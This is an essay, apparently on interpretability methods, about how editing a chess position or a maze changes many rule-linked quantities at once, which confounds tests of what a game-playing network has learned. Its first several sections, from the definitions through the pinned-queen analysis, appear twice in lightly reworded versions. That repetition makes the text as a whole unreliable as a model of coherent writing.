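# Rule-coupled confounds: when one edit to a game changes many derived quantities

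## What else changes when one piece moves or one wall is added?

A rule-coupled confound is an unwanted change that the rules of a game produce when an experimenter makes a deliberate one. It arises when researchers test what a game-playing neural network has learned. They might remove a pawn from a chessboard or add a wall to a maze, then check whether the network plays differently. A difference in play doesn't by itself show that the network responded to the feature they meant to change, such as a threat against a queen or the length of the route to a goal. Many features depend on the position of the pieces or walls, so one small edit usually changes several at once, and the network may have responded to any of them.

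This is a special case of confounding, where a second factor varies along with the one under study and could account for the result. Random assignment deals with most confounders in a medical trial, but it does not help much here. Even if a researcher tosses a coin to decide which positions lose their pawn, removing the pawn still lowers the pawn count by one.

### The agent, the state and the edit

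The agent in these experiments is a network that receives a description of the game and returns a decision. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is the standard example. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write its network as

(**p**, v) = f(**z**⁰)

where **z**⁰ is the input as a list of numbers, **p** gives a probability for each possible next move, and v is the expected outcome of the game. The full program adds a search that calls the network many times, but they studied the network alone. Leela Chess Zero, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe as the strongest neural chess engine, has the same two outputs. Maze agents can be simpler. The one that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving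 Policy Network*, took apart receives a small colour picture of the maze and chooses among five actions: the four directions and standing still.

A *state* is the full description of the game at one moment, including the pieces or walls, whose turn it is, and anything else the rules use, such as whether a player may still castle. An *edit* is a change the experimenter makes to a state, and it need not be a legal move. For example, no rule of chess lets White delete its own pawn, and deleting one doesn't pass the turn to Black as a move would. How to make an edit can also depend on how a network encodes the game. AlphaZero's input holds the current board and the seven before it, so an experimenter who deletes a pawn has to decide whether to delete it from the earlier boards too. If the pawn stays on those boards, the input describes a pawn that vanished between two turns.

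A *derived quantity* is anything you can compute from the state using the rules or a definition, such as the number of legal moves, a map of attacked squares, or the length of a shortest path. McGrath and colleagues define a chess "concept" this way, as a function c that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Another adds up material, counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. They list 93 functions from the chess engine Stockfish and 116 of their own.

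The effect of an edit on a concept is then a subtraction. If the edit turns state s into state s′, the change is

Δc = c(s′) − c(s).

Sandmann and colleagues use this formula for changes caused by legal moves, and it works equally well for edits. The *target concept* is the derived quantity that the experimenter thinks the agent uses. A change in any other derived quantity is a *side effect*. A side effect is a rule-coupled confound if the rules or definitions force it and it could itself explain the agent's response.

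Experimenters can examine a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, as well as the move it chooses. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations at the end of each of its twenty layers. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a concept from these activations. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. As they point out, the probe's success could also come from something else that varies with the concept.

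*Activation patching* intervenes in a network's computation instead of just reading it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran Leela on a chess puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. Doing this in layer 10, on the square where the player's second move of the solution would land, cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues state that the choice of corruption determines which mechanisms the method can reveal. Any difference between the two boards may change the activations, so the patch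 can also carry over side effects of the edit.

### A pawn in front of a rook

In an example chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and a pawn on a2, and Black has a king on g8 and a queen on a8. It is White's move. Letters name the columns, called files, and numbers name the rows, called ranks, counting from White's side. The rook and the queen stand at opposite ends of the a-file, with White's pawn between them.

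Suppose the target concept is "White's rook attacks Black's queen". The obvious edit is to delete the pawn between them. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a rook moves any distance along its file or rank but may not pass over another piece, so deleting the pawn creates the attack.

Removing the pawn also raises the rook's legal moves from five to twelve. Before the edit, the rook could only move sideways, to any square from b1 to f1. Now it can also move to any square from a2 to a7 or capture the queen on a8. White's king has three legal moves in both positions, since the queen's long diagonal covers g2 and h1. The pawn's two moves are lost, so White's total rises from 10 to 15. White also loses a point of material and its only passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the far rank. The queen now attacks the rook, and the rook's capture on a8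 would give check along the eighth rank, whereas White had no checking move before.

Moving the pawn to b2 instead of deleting it avoids the loss of material. The rook again has twelve moves and the king three, but the pawn still has its two, so White has 17 in total.

A *change table* shows how each edit changes the derived quantities, with one row per edit and one column per quantity. In the unedited position, the seven quantities are 0, 0, 6, 5, 10, 1 and 0, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

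| Edit | Rook attacks queen | Queen attacks rook | White's material | Rook moves | White's legal moves | White's passed pawns | White can give check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pawn on a2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +7 | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Move the pawn from a2 to b2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +7 | +7 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the network's value for White rises after the deletion. This rise is the *bundled effect* of the edit, meaning the agent's response with all the side effects included. The lost pawn and the attack on White's rook are poor explanations, since neither should make a network that plays decent chess value White's position more highly. The extra moves could explain the rise. Freedom of movement is generally good in chess, and Stockfish scores it. A network that counted White's moves and did not detect threats to queens would also give the edited position a higher value.

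Moving the pawn to b2 rules out material and passed pawns as explanations, but it changes the number of legal moves by more, +7 instead of +5. It also has side effects that the table leaves out. The queen no longer attacks the pawn and the rook no longer protects it, as they did on a2, and the pawn now attacks a3 and c3 instead of b3. Anyone who records only the quantities they already worry about will miss changes like these.

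Four of the columns, including the target concept, have the same entry in both rows, so running both edits cannot show which of the four the network responds to. The rules of chess link the two attack columns. A queen can make every move that a rook can make, and a piece that blocks the line for one blocks it for the other. So whenever a rook attacks a queen on an ordinary chessboard, the queen also attacks the rook. This holds even when one of them could not legally capture without exposing its own king, because FIDE's definition still counts that piece as attacking.

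Published one-piece edits also change several quantities at once. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations for their chess moves match the moves themselves. One experiment shifts a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, keeping each position legal. The generated move changed in 96% of the variants. The shift tests only whether the model reacts to a nearby position or repeats a generic story, and is not meant to preserve the puzzle's solution. The bundled changes are harmless for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to read the 96% as sensitivity to king safety or any other single concept. In the five-piece position above, moving White's king from g1 to h1 puts it in check from the queen and reduces White's legal moves from 10 to 2.

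### A wall in a small maze

Mazes have fewer rules than chess, which might make edits cleaner. In an open three-by-three grid, an agent moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. It starts at (1,1) and the goal is at (3,1), where the first number is the column. The shortest path takes two steps, through (2,1).

A wall on (2,1) forces the agent to go around through (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2), which lengthens the path from two steps to four. If path length is the target concept, the edit changes it as intended and keeps the straight-line distance from start to goal at 2. But (2,1) is also next to the start, so the number of moves available there falls from 2 to 1, and the best first step changes from sideways to up. An agent that hesitates in the edited maze, or takes a different first step, may be responding to the longer route, but it may equally be responding to the wall beside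 it.

In this grid, any single new wall that lengthens the path also removes a move at the start, because the only two-step route has one intermediate square and that square is next to the start. The reverse does not hold, since a wall on (1,2) cuts the moves at the start from 2 to 1 but leaves the path at two steps. In a longer grid with the goal at (5,1), a wall on (3,1) lengthens the path from four steps to six, while the start and the goal both keep two open neighbours. So whether a side effect is unavoidable depends on the rules, the initial state and the edits the experimenter allows.

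In the mazes that Mini and colleagues worked with, the agent is a mouse and the goal is a piece of cheese. Each maze has no loops, so exactly one shortest route connects any two squares, and there is no detour if that route is blocked. Adding one wall can therefore leave the path length unchanged or cut the mouse off from the cheese, but it can't make the path longer. To lengthen the path, an experimenter also has to open a wall somewhere else, which makes at least two changes.

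Editing a wall can change whether the mouse can reach the cheese, which is easy to overlook because the cheese itself has not moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which trains agents on mazes that an automatic procedure keeps modifying, notes that its own wall edits may have this effect. In the three-by-three grid, a second wall on (3,2) would cut the mouse off from the cheese.

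### The pinned queen

McGrath and colleagues describe the general difficulty when discussing the limits of their probes. They had particular reason to care about whether one side can capture the other's queen. Among the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score made its worst errors, twelve had predictions too favourable to White, and in all twelve Black's queen could be captured. This hints that the network's activations contain information about the possible capture. An obvious follow-up would be to switch the concept off and see what the network does.

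They object that one cannot always do so cleanly. Suppose a queen is in an absolute pin, between its own king and an enemy piece that attacks along the same line. Then, they argue, nobody can set "can capture queen" to 0 without setting "in check" to 1 and changing a whole range of other concepts.

We can test this with a small position. White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, Black has a king on d8 and a queen on d5, and it is Black's turn. The turn matters because their "in check" concept refers to the side about to move, while "can capture queen" exists for either side. If it were White's turn, taking the queen off the d-file would make the position illegal, because Black can't end a move with its king under attack.

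At the outset White's rook could capture the queen if White had the turn, Black is not in check, and the queen has six legal moves. (An absolutely pinned queen is not quite immobile. It may slide along the line of the pin, and it may capture the piece that pins it.) White's material minus Black's is −4. These are the changes that five different edits make:

| Edit | White can capture queen | Black in check | Black's queen pinned | Queen's legal moves | White's material minus Black's |
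|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the queen from d5 to a5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Remove White's rook | −1 | 0 | −1 | +20 | −5 |
| Add a white pawn on d3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +18 | +1 |
| Move White's rook from d1 to a1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +20 | 0 |
| Add a black rook on a1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The first row supports the argument. As in that row, moving the queen to any square off the d-file lets the rook attack the king. An experimenter who may change only the queen therefore cannot set "can capture queen" to 0 without also creating a check.

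Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because an experimenter may also change other pieces. Removing the rook, blocking it with a pawn or moving it aside ends the threat to the queen without any check. But each of these edits also releases the queen from the pin and gives it 18 to 20 additional moves, drastically changing what Black can do next. If a network then rated Black's chances higher, the reason could be either the queen's safety or its additional moves.

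In the last row, a black rook on a1 pins White's rook to White's king, so capturing the queen would be illegal because it would expose the king on g1. The black queen stays pinned, since under FIDE's laws a piece gives check even when it could not legally move. The edit leaves check, pin and queen moves unchanged, but it gives Black an extra rook and pins White's. It also changes the target concept only if "can capture" means "can legally capture" rather than "attacks" in FIDE's sense. McGrath and colleagues describe their function as true if the side can capture the opponent's queen, which could mean either, so an experimenter would have to choose a definition before filling in the table.

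So the example proves somewhat less than its wording suggests, and I think its point survives anyway.

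## What else changes when one piece moves or one wall is added?

A rule-coupled confound is an unwanted change that results, under the rules of a game, from a change an experimenter makes on purpose. It can arise when researchers test what a game-playing neural network has learned. They might take a pawn off a chessboard or add a wall to a maze, then check whether the network plays differently. If it does, they would like to conclude that the network responds to the feature they meant to change, such as a threat against a queen or the length of the route to a goal. But one small edit usually changes several such features at once, and the network may have responded to any of them.

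This is a special case of confounding, where a second factor varies along with the one under study and could account for the result. Random assignment deals with most confounders in a medical trial, but it does not help much here. Even if a researcher tosses a coin to decide which positions lose their pawn, removing the pawn always lowers the pawn count by one.

### The agent, the state and the edit

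The agent in these experiments is a network that receives a description of the game and returns a decision. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is the standard example. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write its network as

(**p**, v) = f(**z**⁰)

where **z**⁰ is the input as a list of numbers, **p** gives a probability for each possible next move, and v is the expected outcome of the game. The full program adds a search that calls the network many times, but they studied the network alone. Leela Chess Zero, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe as the strongest neural chess engine, has the same two outputs. Maze agents can be simpler. The one that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving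 Policy Network*, took apart receives a small colour picture of the maze and chooses among five actions: the four directions and standing still.

A *state* is the full description of the game at one moment: the pieces or walls, whose turn it is, and anything else the rules use, such as whether a player may still castle. An *edit* is a change that the experimenter makes to a state, and it need not be a legal move. For example, White can't legally delete its own pawn, and the deletion doesn't pass the turn to Black as a move would. The experimenter also has to consider how a network encodes the game. AlphaZero's input includes the current board and the seven before it, so an experimenter who deletes a pawn has to decide whether to delete it from the earlier boards too. If the pawn stays on those boards, the input shows it vanishing between two turns.

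A *derived quantity* is anything one can compute from the state using the rules or a definition, such as a count of legal moves, a map of attacked squares, or the length of a shortest path. McGrath and colleagues define a chess "concept" this way, as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Another adds up material at 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Their list has 93 functions from the chess engine Stockfish and 116 of their own.

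The effect of an edit on a concept is then a subtraction. If the edit turns state s into state s′, the change is

Δc = c(s′) − c(s).

Sandmann and colleagues apply this formula to changes caused by legal moves, and it works equally well for edits. The *target concept* is the derived quantity that the experimenter thinks the agent uses. A *side effect* is a change in any other derived quantity. A side effect is a rule-coupled confound if the rules or definitions force it and it could explain the agent's response.

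Experimenters can examine a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, as well as the move it chooses. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations at the end of each of its twenty layers. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a concept from these activations. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A probe's success shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that the network uses the concept. As they point out, its success also does not distinguish the concept from something that varies with it.

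*Activation patching* intervenes in a network's computation instead of reading it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran Leela on a chess puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. Patching the square where the player's second move of the solution would land, in layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues state that the choice of corruption determines which mechanisms the method can reveal. Any difference between the two boards may change the activations, so the patch can also include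 side effects of the edit.

### A pawn in front of a rook

In this example, a chess position has five pieces and it is White's move. White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and a pawn on a2. Black has a king on g8 and a queen on a8. Letters name the columns (files) and numbers name the rows (ranks), counting from White's side. The rook and queen are at opposite ends of the a-file, with White's pawn blocking the path between them.

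Suppose the target concept is "White's rook attacks Black's queen", and a pawn stands between the two pieces. The obvious edit is to delete the pawn. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a rook moves any distance along its file or rank but may not pass over another piece, so deleting the pawn lets the rook attack the queen.

Removing the pawn also changes many other quantities. Before the edit, the rook has five moves, sideways to b1 through f1. Afterwards it has twelve, because it can also go to any square from a2 to a7 or capture on a8. The pawn's two moves are gone. White's king has three legal moves in both states, since the queen covers g2 and h1 along the long diagonal. White's total therefore rises from 10 to 15. White has also lost a point of material and its only passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the far rank. The queen now attacks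 the rook along the opened line. Capturing on a8 would give check along the eighth rank, whereas White had no checking move before.

Moving the pawn to b2 instead of deleting it avoids the loss of material. The rook again has twelve moves and the king three, but the pawn keeps its two, so White has 17 in total.

A *change table* shows what each edit changes, with one row per edit and one column per derived quantity. In the unedited position, the seven quantities are 0, 0, 6, 5, 10, 1 and 0, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

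| Edit | Rook attacks queen | Queen attacks rook | White's material | Rook moves | White's legal moves | White's passed pawns | White can give check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pawn on a2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +7 | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Move the pawn from a2 to b2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +7 | +7 | 0 | +1 |

If the network's value for White rises after the deletion, that rise is the *bundled effect* of the edit, meaning the agent's response with all the side effects included. The lost pawn and the new attack on White's rook are poor explanations for the rise, since a network that plays decent chess should not rate White's position higher for either. White's extra moves could explain it, because freedom of movement is generally good in chess, and Stockfish's evaluation includes a term for it. A network that counted White's moves but had learned nothing about threats to queens would also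 prefer the edited position.

Moving the pawn to b2 rules out material and passed pawns as explanations, but it makes the legal-move confound larger, at +7 instead of +5. It also has side effects that the table leaves out. On a2, the queen attacked the pawn and the rook protected it, but on b2 neither does. The pawn now attacks a3 and c3 instead of only b3. Someone who records only the quantities they already worry about will miss these changes.

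Four of the columns, including the target concept, have the same entry in both rows, so the experimenter can't learn from running both edits which of the four the network responds to. For the two attack columns, this follows from the rules of chess. A queen can make every move that a rook can make, and a piece that blocks the line for one blocks it for the other. So whenever a rook attacks a queen on an ordinary chessboard, the queen attacks the rook. This holds without exception under FIDE's definition, which counts a piece as attacking even when it could not legally capture without exposing its own king.

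One-piece edits in published experiments also change several quantities at once. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tests whether the explanations that language models give for their chess moves match the moves themselves. One of its experiments shifts a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, keeping each position legal, to see whether the model reacts to a nearby position or repeats a generic story. The generated move changed in 96% of the variants. The edits aren't designed to preserve the puzzle's solution, and for this test it doesn't matter that they change several quantities. But it would be a mistake to read the 96% as sensitivity to the king's safety, or to any other single concept. In the five-piece position above, for example, shifting White's king one square from g1 to h1 puts it in check from the queen and reduces White's legal moves from 10 to 2.

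### A wall in a small maze

Mazes have fewer rules than chess, so an edit to a maze might change fewer other things. In an open three-by-three grid, an agent moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. It starts at (1,1) and the goal is at (3,1), where the first number is the column. The shortest path takes two steps, through (2,1).

Adding a wall on (2,1) forces the agent to go around through (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2), which lengthens the path from two steps to four. If path length is the target concept, the edit changes it as intended and leaves the straight-line distance from start to goal at 2. But (2,1) is next to the start, so the wall also reduces the number of moves available there from 2 to 1 and changes the best first step from sideways to up. An agent that takes a different first step in the edited maze may be responding to the longer route or only to the wall beside it.

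In this grid, a single new wall can't lengthen the path without also removing a move at the start, because the only two-step route passes through one intermediate square, which is next to the start. A wall can still remove a move without lengthening the path. A wall on (1,2) cuts the moves at the start from 2 to 1 and leaves the path at two steps. In a longer grid, with the goal at (5,1), a wall on (3,1) lengthens the path from four steps to six, while the start and the goal both keep two open neighbours. The side effects an experimenter can't avoid therefore depend partly on the state they begin with and the edits they allow themselves.

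In the mazes that Mini and colleagues used, the agent is a mouse and the goal is a piece of cheese. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route connects any two squares. Adding a wall either leaves the length of the path to the cheese unchanged or cuts the cheese off completely. It can never make the path longer. To lengthen the route, an experimenter also has to open a wall somewhere else, so the edit involves at least two changes.

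Reachability is easy to overlook because the cheese has not moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies maze agents that learn the wrong goal, notes that some of its maze edits leave the cheese in place but may change whether the mouse can reach it. In the three-by-three grid, adding a second wall on (3,2) would also change whether the mouse can reach the cheese.

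### The pinned queen

McGrath and colleagues describe the general difficulty when discussing the limits of their probes. They had reason to care about one concept in particular, whether a side can capture the other's queen. Among the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score made its worst errors, twelve had predictions too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. This hints that the network's activations reflect the possible capture. An obvious follow-up would be to switch the concept off and see what the network does.

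They object that one cannot always change one concept without changing others. Suppose a queen is in an absolute pin, standing between its own king and an enemy piece that attacks along the same line. Then, they argue, one cannot set "can capture queen" to 0 without setting "in check" to 1 and changing many other concepts.

A small position is enough to test this. White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1. Black has a king on d8 and a queen on d5, and it is Black's turn. The turn matters because their "in check" concept refers to the side about to move, while "can capture queen" exists for either side. If it were White's turn, taking the queen off the d-file would make the position illegal, because Black would have ended its turn with its king under attack.

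At the outset White's rook could capture the queen if White had the turn, Black is not in check, and the queen has six legal moves. (An absolutely pinned queen is not quite immobile. It may slide along the line of the pin, and it may capture the piece that pins it.) White's material minus Black's is −4. Five different edits make these changes:

| Edit | White can capture queen | Black in check | Black's queen pinned | Queen's legal moves | White's material minus Black's |
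|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the queen from d5 to a5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Remove White's rook | −1 | 0 | −1 | +20 | −5 |
| Add a white pawn on d3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +18 | +1 |
| Move White's rook from d1 to a1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +20 | 0 |
| Add a black rook on a1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Moving the queen to a5, or to any other square off the d-file, supports the argument because the rook then attacks the king. An experimenter who can change only the queen cannot set "can capture queen" to 0 without also putting the king in check.

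Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because an experimenter may change other pieces. Removing the rook, blocking it with a pawn or moving it aside would each end the threat to the queen without any check. But all three edits also release the queen from the pin and give it 18 to 20 additional moves, which drastically changes Black's options. If the network's value for Black went up, the cause might be the queen's safety or its additional moves.

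Adding the black rook on a1 pins White's rook to White's king, so capturing the queen would expose the king on g1 and be illegal. The black queen stays pinned, because under FIDE's laws a piece gives check even when it could not legally move. The edit leaves check, pin and queen moves unchanged, but it gives Black an extra rook and pins White's rook. It also changes the target concept only if "can capture" means "can legally capture", not "attacks" in FIDE's sense. McGrath and colleagues describe their function as true if the side can capture the opponent's queen, which allows both readings, so an experimenter would have to settle the definition before filling in the table.

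An edit can avoid the check, but all five edits in the table change something besides the target. McGrath and colleagues also considered altering the network's activations instead of the board, but worried that this could push the network into states far from any that arose in training.

### Forced coupling and accidents of the sample

Quantities can also vary together when no rule links them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same moves. When the cheese later appeared at random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. No rule of the maze tied the cheese to the corner, so moving the cheese was enough to break the correlation.

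Chess databases also contain accidental correlations of this kind. McGrath and colleagues measured how each of AlphaZero's activations varies with the presence of each piece on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One first-layer activation depends only on the three-by-three block of squares around e4, so rooks on a1 and a8 cannot affect it. It still varies with them because the pattern it detects occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks have usually not moved yet.

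To tell an accidental coupling from a forced one, one can look for a legal state in which the relationship between the two quantities does not hold. No such state exists for "rook attacks queen" and "queen attacks rook".

A route through a maze can never be shorter than the straight line between its ends, but how closely path length tracks straight-line distance depends on the mazes. Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge at a "decision square". Between that square and the cheese, step distance and straight-line distance had a correlation of 0.886. They also show a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances but very different step distances, and the mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese when the route is long. The pair shows that the two distances can vary separately, but it does not isolate the effect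 of step distance, because the walls differ between the two mazes and other quantities may differ with them.

The correlation between step distance and straight-line distance to the decision square makes it hard to tell from a regression which one the network uses. A regression on these two distances and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Accuracy fell only to 81.9% without step distance and to 81.7% without straight-line distance to the decision square, because either one can largely stand in for the other. Mini and colleagues were confident about step distance and more cautious about the straight-line distance.

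More mazes from the same generator would barely change that correlation, but a different generator or a few hand-made mazes could lower it. No choice of positions will help in the case of a rook and a queen on an open file.

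## What would it mean to change one concept and nothing else?

Medicine has a version of this problem that is easier to follow than the chess one. Total cholesterol is, in a simplified account, the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Suppose researchers want to know how total cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), worked through an invented case where each component is either low or high:

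| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk of heart disease could be 10% or 80%. In the example's population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. Compared with that rate, setting the total to medium could cut the risk by almost four-fifths or raise it by about two-thirds.

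Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. A randomised trial would not expose this ambiguity. If everyone in the treatment group took a drug that reached a medium total cholesterol by lowering LDL, the trial would yield a single figure, with no sign in the data that a different drug could reach the same total with the opposite result. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that someone who doesn't know how the total will change should report the whole range of effects, put probabilities on the different ways of producing the change, or answer "can't tell".

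### Three ways to add two moves

A side's *mobility*, its number of legal moves, is also a sum, with one term for each piece. In the five-piece position from section 1, where White's pawn on a2 stands between its rook and Black's queen, White's king has three moves, the rook five and the pawn two. Suppose an experimenter wants to raise White's mobility by two. At least three edits would do it:

| Edit | King's moves | Rook's moves | Pawns' moves | White's mobility |
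|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move Black's queen from a8 to c8 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Move White's king from g1 to h2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Add a white pawn on c2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

With the queen on c8, the king can go to g2 and h1, which the queen used to cover. With the king on h2, the rook can move along the first rank as far as h1. The new pawn adds two moves of its own.

Suppose a network's evaluation increases with the number of moves a rook has but doesn't depend on king or pawn moves. Two experimenters each raise mobility by exactly two, one by moving the king and the other by moving the queen. Leaving other side effects aside, the first would conclude that the network uses mobility, and the second would conclude that it doesn't.

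Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give a formula for how much the method of change can matter. Their main concern is a statistical technique for estimating effects without an experiment, but the formula applies to experiments too. Let a total A be a weighted sum of components, A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and let a unit increase in component j raise the outcome by βⱼ. If someone raises A by one unit in such a way that component j changes by dⱼ on average, the outcome changes by

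β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ, where α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ = 1.

The second equation guarantees that the total rises by one, but many values of the dⱼ satisfy it. In one of their simulations, two components have equal weights of 1 and effects of 1 and 2, so the effect of raising the total by one is 2 − d₁. As d₁ goes from −2 to 2, this effect falls from 4 to 0. When d₁ is 2, the first component rises by two and the second falls by one, so their effects on the outcome cancel. Tsao and colleagues conclude that any causal claim about a total presupposes some way of distributing the change among the components, even if nobody states it.

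The distribution stops mattering in a case Tsao and colleagues call *proportional aggregation*, where each component's effect is the same multiple of its weight. Every legal move has weight 1 in mobility, so for this to hold, an extra rook move, king move or pawn move would all need to have the same effect on the network. Tsao and colleagues think the matching assumption about education is rather strong, since it implies that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school. I see no reason to think the assumption is more plausible for chess pieces.

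A total can also be a good variable for one outcome and a bad one for another. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines give both medium mixtures the same probability of heart disease, 0.3. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, depends on the mixture. Likewise, a network's value for White might rise by the same amount with each additional legal move, while its choice of move depends heavily on which piece gained the legal move.

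### Specifying what stays the same

An experimenter can make an ambiguous instruction definite by specifying which other quantities should stay the same. Standard causal models handle this badly when the quantities are linked by definition. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each one that depends on others. The modeller represents an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a constant, and can do this to any number of variables at once. This makes sense for causes and effects. Pressing a switch normally lights a lamp, for example, but someone can remove the bulb so that the lamp stays off while the switch is on.

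Nobody can set a sum independently of its parts. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out that a standard causal model lets the modeller set LDL cholesterol to 120 mg/dL, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. They therefore add a *constraint*, a list of the combinations of values that can occur together. After an intervention, the possible outcomes are the combinations that satisfy both the constraint and the remaining causal equations.

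Suppose a patient's diet determines each component through its own equation, and someone sets the total to a higher value. The equations keep the components at their old values, but the constraint requires them to add up to the new total. No values satisfy both the equations and the constraint, so the intervention has no solution.

To deal with this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation called disc, short for "disconnect". Disconnecting a variable removes its causal equation, so that only the constraint restricts its value. Their full example includes a third component, VLDL. If someone sets the total to a new value T and disconnects only LDL, then HDL and VLDL keep their old values and

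LDL = T − HDL − VLDL.

If they disconnect all three components, any values that add up to T are allowed, and the manipulation is ambiguous again.

The same operation distinguishes different ways of changing a single coordinate. Their example is a point on a plane, described by its horizontal position x, its height y, its distance R from the origin and its angle θ. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, and we want to change x to 4. We can slide the point sideways to (4, 4), which keeps its height but increases its distance to about 5.7. We can slide it outward along the line from the origin to (4, 5.33), which keeps its angle. Or we can rotate it around the origin to (4, 3), which keeps its distance. Each method disconnects a different pair of the other three variables. Some changes are impossible with a given method. For example, rotation can't bring x to 6, because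 no point 5 units from the origin has an x greater than 5.

Edits to a chessboard work much like this, except that the board determines every derived quantity. Of the three edits, only moving the king to h2 raises White's mobility by two and keeps the king's and pawns' moves the same. No edit can let the rook attack the queen on an open file without also letting the queen attack the rook, whatever one disconnects.

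Holding components fixed also changes which quantity is being studied. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, notes that if a total has two components and the experimenter holds one fixed, an intervention on the total becomes an intervention on the other. An experimenter who adds two moves while holding the king's and pawns' moves fixed is therefore studying the rook's mobility, and should report the result as an effect of rook mobility.

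Dong distinguishes ambiguous variables from "ham-handed" interventions, which affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable under study. Exercise and dieting may both reduce obesity but lower mortality by different amounts, because each also affects health in other ways. That difference does not show that obesity itself lacks a definite effect. Deleting a pawn to expose a queen is ham-handed, since the network may respond to the missing pawn as well as to the threat to the queen. The experimenter can keep the concept here and look for a better edit, but with an ambiguous total like mobility, the experimenter first has to decide which component to change.

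### Bundled and isolated effects

An experimenter also needs to define precisely the quantity they want to measure. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, do this for text, where features are at least as hard to separate as in chess. They want to know how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects its readers. Humorous film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so simply comparing humorous and humourless scripts would mix the effects of humour and optimism.

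Their definition carries over to games with a change of symbols. Let c be the target concept, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let r be the values of all the rival quantities on the experimenter's list. Y is the agent's response, such as its value for White. The *isolated effect* is

τ\* = E[Y(c = 1, r) − Y(c = 0, r)], with r drawn from P\*.

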